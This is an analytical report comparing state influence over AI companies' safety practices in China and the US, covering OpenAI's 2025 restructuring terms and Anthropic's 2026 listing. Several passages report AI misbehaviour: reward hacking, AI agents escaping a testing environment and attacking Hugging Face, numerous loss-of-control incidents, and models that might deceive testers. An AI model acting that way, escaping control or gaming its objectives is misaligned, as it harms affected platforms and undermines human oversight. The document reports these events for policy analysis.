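Concordia AI also tests models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both findings cover frontier models as a group, so they don't show whether Chinese companies do worse than American ones.

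### Narrower safety or faster safety

State influence may narrow safety to what the state cares about. This fits well with the events of 2025, when the state's benchmark came to cover only hallucination and the Chinese companies on the Seoul list did not fulfill their commitments. But state influence may not be the reason they didn't. They did not face the legal deadlines that the Future of Life Institute mentions for American companies, and they had little money to spare for work that customers don't pay for.

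State influence may also spread safety practices faster than companies would on their own. Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments over nine months, whereas 17 signed the alliance's pledge at once. The alliance's pledges can also become law. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups, led by CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a joint pledge that Singer sees as the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The deepfake rules took effect about three years later, in January 2023. The order to set up ethics committees came only 16 months after the 17 companies promised to create safety teams, though it also covers many organisations that had promised nothing.

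Companies also took safety measures in the autumn of 2026, after officials had turned to frontier risks. In September and October, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had a new safety department, Moonshot had put curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek had taken measures against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing its task as intended. Officials' warnings may have prompted some of this, but the companies' models were also becoming more dangerous, and they had foreign customers to reassure.

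The narrowing argument fits 2025 better, and the spreading argument fits 2026 better. This suggests that the companies' safety work widens and narrows with the state's attention, although two years is a short record. If so, tests for loss of control should improve over the next year or so, now that the regulator has raised the subject, but the progress may be shallow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the agencies with authority over AI in both China and the United States lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models. A ministry that can easily count ethics committees would struggle to tell whether a model was deceiving its testers.

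The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the hardest to explain by state priorities, because Zhipu made it at a summit in Seoul before China had a comparable pledge. Of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu has visibly come closest to acting on this promise, with its staged release of GLM-5.3.

### Promises and the listing veto

No public evidence links any of these promises to control over listings. None of the five grounds on which the CSRC can bar an overseas listing mentions AI safety, although the national security ground is vague enough to cover it. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had listed years before they signed the alliance's promises. Huawei, which also signed, belongs to its employees and has no plans to list.

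Zhipu and MiniMax had more reason to please the CSRC because their research spending far exceeded their revenue. MiniMax spent $180 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue, and Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue in the first half of the year. Both signed the two sets of promises well before they listed. Zhipu signed at Seoul about 20 months before its listing, and MiniMax signed about 11 months before its own. Companies often prepare for a listing for years, so the two may have signed to look responsible to officials, but the timing fits equally well with wanting to look responsible to customers abroad.

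The companies that acted in the autumn of 2026 are a slightly better test. Moonshot was waiting to list in Hong Kong. Zhipu had announced a second listing in Shanghai in June, to raise 15 billion yuan (Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026)), which requires the CSRC's registration (Stockopedia, 2026). But ByteDance and DeepSeek also strengthened their safety work in the same weeks, and neither is known to have applied to list, so pressure from a pending application can't explain what they did. Nye and Sun's idea of proactive alignment doesn't fit the December 2024 signing either, because a ministry's alliance had organised it.

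A link could still develop once AI companies can use the STAR board's fifth listing standard, which requires a state-approved product. China formally treats the registration of AI services as a filing rather than an approval, and Zhipu told Hong Kong investors that none of its products had needed regulatory approval. If the CSRC nevertheless accepts registration as the approval, a company will have to pass the content tests for registration to list in Shanghai under that standard, but it could still list without testing its models for loss of control.

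## State approval of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California used OpenAI's need for capital to obtain safety terms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted a corporate structure that would let it raise more money, and the two officials could challenge the change in court. In October 2025 they agreed not to, after OpenAI accepted conditions that included preserving a committee that can stop the release of a model. In China, no rule makes a stock market listing depend on how well a company tests its models for dangerous behaviour.

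### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit business to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that business. Investors' earnings were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI, so it could choose not to sell it.

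By 2025 OpenAI wanted sums that few investors would supply while their returns were capped. Investors would lose everything if the company failed, and the cap would limit their gains if it succeeded. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion funding round announced in March 2025, could halve the amount if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required.

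Under OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, the whole business would have been run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

### Why two state officials could object

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors sell its assets too cheaply, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

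Control of OpenAI's business was probably the nonprofit's most valuable asset, and the nonprofit would have given it up under the December 2024 plan. The attorneys general could therefore ask whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price and whether it could still pursue its mission afterwards. They could do this only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so no attorney general had a comparable basis for review.

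Neither official had to approve the deal. To stop it, either would have had to sue and persuade a judge. But a lawsuit could easily have run past SoftBank's deadline. If OpenAI had seen a one in four chance of that (an invented figure), the expected loss of funding would have been

0.25 × $20bn = $5bn.

OpenAI had good reason to settle, even though other investors might have filled some of the gap and it would have kept the shares it didn't sell.

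Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the deal. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

Jennings's office attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also had a commercial reason: the Financial Times had reported in February that it was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. The officials probably weren't the only cause of the change, but they made it a written obligation. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company made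 several changes because of the talks, and said that OpenAI and the public were better off for those changes.

### The conditions

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. Bonta's office signed its agreement with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced largely the same terms the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains 21 numbered promises and procedures, most of which fall into four groups.

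**Directors' duties.** On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On all other questions, including lobbying, they balance the two, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation do on every question.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

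The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission or sell most of the business, and it must give the Foundation access to research, models and staff.

The OpenAI Foundation must tell the California attorney general's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter.

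The 21 days are a warning period and give the attorney general no veto. If Bonta disliked a change of control, he would have to use those three weeks to negotiate or go to court. The agreement has no end date and ends only if both sides consent in writing, but some of the promises in it can lapse sooner:

| Condition | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The Foundation, by replacing directors; California, in court | Until the Foundation consents to a change in the company's charter |
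| The committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; California, in court | No end date, though OpenAI may change the committee's authority after telling California |
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation; California, in court | As long as the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its board may give up |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | California, in court | Until both sides end the agreement |

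A San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement. The only parties are Bonta's office and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so OpenAI's users and critics probably can't sue under the agreement. Because the company isn't a party, Bonta would have to act against it through the Foundation or under other laws.

Some of the promises are too loose to enforce. OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, a requirement that almost any measure would satisfy. It must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document in which OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project was close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates, points out that this promise isn't legally binding because the company's certificate of incorporation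 leaves it out.

### How it differed from a listing veto

The attorneys general applied published law on charities, and a judge could have overruled them. They published their conditions and the main reasons for them. A Chinese company that the CSRC holds back may get none of this. The CSRC can also stop a listing simply by not registering it, while the attorneys general would have had to go to court to stop the restructuring.

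There was no effective deadline, however. Jennings's review took 384 days, though OpenAI spent part of that time rewriting its plan. Companies on Shanghai's STAR board took an average of 228 days to go from application to trading.

The officials also had wide discretion over what to ask for. In September 2025 they warned OpenAI about the safety of children who use ChatGPT, days after meeting its lawyers about the restructuring, according to the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). A promise about teenagers then appeared in the California agreement. So did a promise to keep both headquarters in California, which has little to do with protecting a charity's assets. (The directors can still move them if their legal duties require it.)

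Outsiders can't tell what other demands the officials made and then dropped, because the bargaining was private. When the deal closed, OpenAI still hadn't published the September 2024 board document that sets out the safety committee's full powers.

Officials had their own reasons to want a deal. The agreement opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's jobs and taxes, and puts the company's benefit to California at more than a billion dollars a year. Delaware earns substantial revenue from incorporating companies, and the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) praises the deal for reinforcing the state's position in corporate governance. A state's threat to refuse approval is weaker when it wants the company to stay, much as Beijing's is when it wants a chip maker to list.

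### Too little or too much

Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The improvement in the Foundation's stake is partly measurable. Press reports in January 2025 put the planned stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The Foundation received 26%, worth $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. At that valuation the earlier range would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the Foundation gained

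$130bn − $95bn = $35bn to $130bn − $45bn = $85bn.

The Foundation also gave up all profits above the old cap, whose value OpenAI has not disclosed. In return, it got the right to more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation, whose directors also decide whether to stop a release, a reason to favour speed.

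The overlap between the two boards is the more serious weakness. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if its own directors would be replacing themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. That criticism also applies to the years before the deal, when the nonprofit's legal control was stronger.

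Others could object that officials shouldn't bargain over a company's governance at all. The best evidence for this view is the headquarters promise, a local economic benefit that an elected official extracted from a company that couldn't risk a lawsuit, and that a court probably wouldn't have ordered. The next attorney general could want something worse, such as a say over what ChatGPT tells people about politics. OpenAI resisted the petition that called for intervention, and in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

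I find this objection weaker for the safety terms than for the headquarters. OpenAI had chosen to be a charity and taken donations as one, when the law already governed changes to a charity's structure. The safety committee already existed, and the agreement mainly stopped OpenAI from quietly weakening it. Letting an official ask for anything in private is still a risk, and publishing the final terms only partly reduces it.

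### What has happened to the conditions

The Foundation had a year to put a second director on its board who didn't also serve the company. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, 2 of the Foundation's 11 directors were then independent of the company's board. This meets Delaware's wording. California's wording is "one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, but the *OpenAI Report Card* treats the condition as met.

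In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement and order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any listing. It argued that evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggested the company had withheld important facts from Bonta. That could matter legally, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

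The most serious test came in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. The committee's clearest power, over model releases, didn't apply because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee can also require safeguards during development, but it isn't publicly known whether it had required any for these tests. California's text does not oblige the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the agreement does. Such an obligation would probably help the committee work better.

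Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the 2025 agreement. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

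The agreement sets no fines, which may explain why Bonta used other laws. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be only

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every customer who was misled. The orders Bonta wants would probably matter more, since they would make OpenAI change how it works and surrender profits from the alleged violations.

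The complaint also suggests that Bonta's office learned little from the quarterly meetings, and it accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that every major lab had identified the same problem (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has publicly ruled on what the 2025 conditions require.

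### OpenAI's plans to list

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave a different reason, the work needed on "safety and alignment" and on how industry and governments could cooperate (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

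Both reasons may be true, but the June report makes it seem less likely that safety was the original cause of the delay. The Hugging Face attack and Bonta's investigation came in between, and either would have made the shares harder to sell. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the SEC to examine Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The SEC can make OpenAI disclose those dealings, but it can't refuse the listing because it disapproves of them.

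Bonta has no veto over a listing either. An ordinary share sale isn't among the events that require 21 days' notice, although it could gradually weaken the Foundation. Other shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. With the 26% it held in October 2025, the Foundation could be outvoted only if about

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%

of the other shares went against it. If new shares cut its stake to 20%, the figure would fall to about 83%.

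## Anthropic's conflict with the US government and its 2026 listing

No one blocked Anthropic's listing. The company, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share that day. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for

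1.127bn × $83 ≈ $93.5bn.

The registration took effect 23 days after the public filing and 170 days after Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. Even the 170-day wait was shorter than the STAR board's 228-day average. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

Other parts of the same government spent 2026 fighting Anthropic. The president told federal agencies to stop using its models, the Pentagon labelled it a risk to national security, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of its products. None of these actions required the SEC's help, so the case shows how much pressure a government can put, even without a veto over listings, on a company that is about to list.

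| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge on the day its chief executive meets the secretary of war |
| Late February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 5 March | Anthropic confirms that the Pentagon has labelled it a supply-chain risk |
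| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
| 27 August | A district court rules largely for Anthropic on the label |
| September | An appeals court panel upholds the label |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 18 November | The SEC declares the registration effective |

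### The limits on military use

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already quarrelling over regulation in 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), the company disagreed with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, about whether federal law should override state AI laws, and supported California's efforts. That October Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company and the administration wanted the same thing, but added, "There are products we will not build and risks we will not take". Axios judged that Anthropic had kept its positions, though the public argument was forcing it into damage control.

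Anthropic's dispute with the government concerned its July 2025 contract, one of four that the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave to AI companies to speed up its use of advanced AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon responded to the dispute by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

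The Pentagon's position is defensible because Congress and the courts already decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own limits might refuse a use in the middle of an operation. Officials also worried about depending on one company. In June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that the department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved the decision right.

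Anthropic argued that some lawful uses are still unacceptable and that a company may decide what it sells. It sued over the label, describing what the government had done as illegal and without precedent, and put the revenue at risk in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Rahman (2026) notes in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that no other American company has publicly received this label, which officials usually keep for organisations working within foreign adversaries.

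The concern about dependence would have justified letting the contract run out and buying from a more flexible supplier, but it doesn't easily justify the label. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts, and most of those customers have nothing to do with weapons.

The courts disagreed about the designation. On 27 August (the date given in *Anthropic IPO Preview*), a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still unresolved when the company went to investors.

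### The pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous abilities in its models and what safeguards it needs before going further. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the central promise was that Anthropic would not start training a stronger model until it could guarantee that its safeguards were good enough. Keeping that promise could have cost the company a great deal.

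Version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Under the new text, two things must be true before a pause comes into question. Anthropic must be leading the field, and the risk of a catastrophe must be material. Take a case in which the company's safeguards aren't ready for its next model:

| Situation | 2023 pledge | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic leads and the risk is material | Stop | Pause comes into question |
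| A rival is level or ahead and the risk is material | Stop | No pause required |
| Anthropic leads but judges the risk to be lower | Stop | No pause required |

The middle row matters most because several companies now build models of similar strength, so Anthropic could face a serious risk and still have no duty to stop.

Anthropic said it made the change because competitors had made no equivalent promise and were moving fast, the political climate had turned against AI regulation, and governments had not passed rules that would hold every company to the same standard. This is a serious argument, because if one company in a close race stops, the others build the dangerous model anyway, and the company that stopped has less influence over how they do it. But outsiders wanted a pledge to stop precisely for close races, when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage. The new condition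 also depends on who is ahead, which is hard to judge and which the company judges for itself. Memorandum reports that independent evaluators found the new standard substantially harder to trigger.

Anthropic published the change on the day Amodei met Hegseth about the military contract, and some critics connect the two. *The Filing*, by the blogger thesythesis.ai, argues that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance". This view rests mainly on the timing, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wanted it to drop, and Hegseth is not known to have asked for the change it published.

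Indirect evidence also suggests that drafting began before the meeting. The new policy gives the board and an outside trust specific duties to approve risk reports, which a company is unlikely to have devised in a few days. Critics had also complained of a gradual loosening before the clash. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of having quietly removed earlier commitments, including one to plan for pauses. If that is right, the 2026 change continued a trend. The longer quarrel with the administration may still have influenced the change, because Anthropic itself named the political climate as a reason.

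Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, doubts that much was lost. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, and that its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do. In her view, neither the Pentagon nor the competition corrupted a good policy. I don't find this fully convincing, because a promise not to train a model is more than marketing if the company would have kept it, though no one can now find out whether Anthropic would have.

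### The Commerce order

On 12 June 2026, eleven days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company had released Fable widely that week. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the ban covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

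Online services collect customers' payment details but usually not their citizenship. The rule concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone late that Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government cited national security and published no fuller explanation. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not released the order. The public could read it only after Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Still, the concern was plausible. Anthropic's prospectus warns that people could misuse its models to write malware and attack infrastructure, and that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities. An official who believed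 a new model posed these risks would want to act in the week of its release, before foreign intelligence services had much time with it.

The legal basis was less clear. Export controls were designed for goods and technical information that leave the country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets an answer. The model stays on the company's computers, and only the text travels. If answers count as exports, the Commerce Department can decide by letter which AI services the rest of the world may use.

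Without the government's reasoning, outsiders can't determine whether the order was punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth was certainly pleased with it, but a different department issued it. The order named two models and did not mention Anthropic's views, and the release of those models explains its timing at least as well as the draft prospectus does. The best argument that it was punishment is the breadth of the ban, since a department worried about Chinese or Russian hackers had little reason to lock out a Canadian engineer who had helped build the model.

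Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The prospectus lists the return of Commerce Department controls as a risk, so the restriction had ended by October at the latest. But the order affected investors quickly. Four days after it was issued, Fortune quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk".

The Commerce order removed the products that give Anthropic's shares their value but left the listing alone, whereas a CSRC official who stops a listing leaves the company's products on sale. A company that expects to list within months has a strong reason to settle such a matter quickly and quietly, because investors will ask about it. It isn't publicly known how much, if anything, Anthropic conceded in the talks.

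### What Anthropic told investors

About 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus describe threats to its business. Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company about to list. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might act outside its control, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

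In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger, and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic sounded alarmed compared with a restaurant chain but calm compared with its own earlier writing. It more likely adopted the calm tone for investors than for officials, since the document is blunt about the government.

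Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Government bodies might investigate the company, treat it worse in contracts, restrict its licences or refuse visas to its staff, while leaving rivals in a similar position alone. The visa risk is practical, since Rahman found that immigration officials approved 219 of the company's workers for H-1B visas, which are for specialised jobs, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years.

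The prospectus lists the open disputes without naming Trump or his administration: the Pentagon's label, the possible return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for checking models before release, and possible antitrust scrutiny of deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. In September, Trump had attacked Amodei online, calling him a "perfect little angel". On 2 October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the company's warning that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue.

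Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), wrote that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior". That goes a little further than the filing, in which Anthropic said it expected to continue but did not promise to.

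These warnings are better evidence of what American law allows than of courage, because any lawyer who had watched the events of June would have insisted on them. Chinese rules forbid banks and lawyers to disparage the country's policies or courts in listing documents. By contrast, Anthropic accused its own government of possible selective enforcement in a document that a federal agency had to review, and the agency let it through in 23 days.

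The listing came somewhat later than expected. In early September, the SEC's rules still allowed a late-September pricing, and prediction markets favoured October. The delay may have had nothing to do with officials. Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a new voting structure at the time, and it had to settle that before listing.

### Who controls the company after the listing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public mission. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, Anthropic said in July when it announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The Trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which elects and removes a majority of the board but has no other general votes and no claim on profits.

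The listing added a second special share. Just before the offering, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven founders. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic gives this share 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The arithmetic leaves public shareholders with nothing to decide. Even if every other holder voted together, the founders would win by

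50.1% − 49.9% = 0.2 percentage points.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the extra votes. Jack Ma gave up his votes at Ant while it waited for permission to list, whereas Anthropic's founders gained theirs before a listing that needed no such permission.

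*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but that one of the four was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties.

Mowshowitz reads the new charter as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The cover page confirms only that employees will hold Class E shares, which vote on limited matters. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as they stay, and the Trust to take over when enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust has become a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its recent appointments fit that description, since Bernanke is an economist and Chris Stubbs, who joined in October, is an astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard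 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

Outsiders can hardly enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that ordinary shareholders can sue over it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Reuters, in a report carried as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that value a 10% stake costs up to

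0.10 × $1,500bn = $150bn,

or somewhat less, because business partners hold shares without votes. The company, the voting trustees and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the people it is supposed to bind.

### Who can stop a release

Before each release, a team at Anthropic analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use. The final decision lies with the people in the table:

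| Who | Power over a release | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Board | Must approve the risk report if the case for release is that rivals create the risk anyway | The Trust elects a majority |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the same reports, and can remove its directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
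| Founders | None directly, but they choose the other directors | They don't choose the Trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | None | |
| Commerce Department | Can restrict who may use a model | Courts, after the fact |

The most useful part of the 2026 policy is the rule that Anthropic's management needs approval from the board and the Trust to rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway. A company will be more tempted to use that argument than any other. Sharma points out that the policy has no way to resolve a disagreement between the board and the Trust, and no one to make sure that their approvals come before the release.

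The board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. The committee helps oversee safety, whereas OpenAI's can halt a release under terms that two attorneys general accepted. No state official has a similar agreement with Anthropic.

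These arrangements all protect the company from its shareholders but not from the government, which took two models off the market in June without the consent of anyone listed in the first five rows of the table.

### What held and what changed

Anthropic kept its limits on military use through the label, the lawsuits and the listing. Money explains part of this. When Anthropic was earning at a rate of $7 billion a year in October 2025, the Pentagon contract was worth at most about ten days of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, when Mowshowitz puts revenue at $16.8 billion, it was worth little more than one day:

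$16.8bn ÷ 92 ≈ $183m.

The label threatened more than the contract, but Anthropic could have absorbed even the hundreds of millions of dollars it feared losing. The company had $131 billion in hand before the offering. It will need much of that money, since its commitments for chips and data centres could reach about $1 trillion by 2045, but it could have survived a late listing.

A listing veto would have changed the calculation. In May private investors had valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic itself received about $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees. Raising that at May's valuation would have cost its owners 9.5% of the company, compared with 6.1% at $1.5 trillion. The difference of 3.4 points is worth about $51 billion, which is probably too high, since private investors would have paid more by November. If refusing the Pentagon had raised the chance of a block by 15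 percentage points (an invented figure), the refusal would have cost

0.15 × $51bn ≈ $7.7bn

in expectation, nearly 40 times the full value of the contract. Amodei might still have refused, but the sum would have been much harder to explain to his investors.

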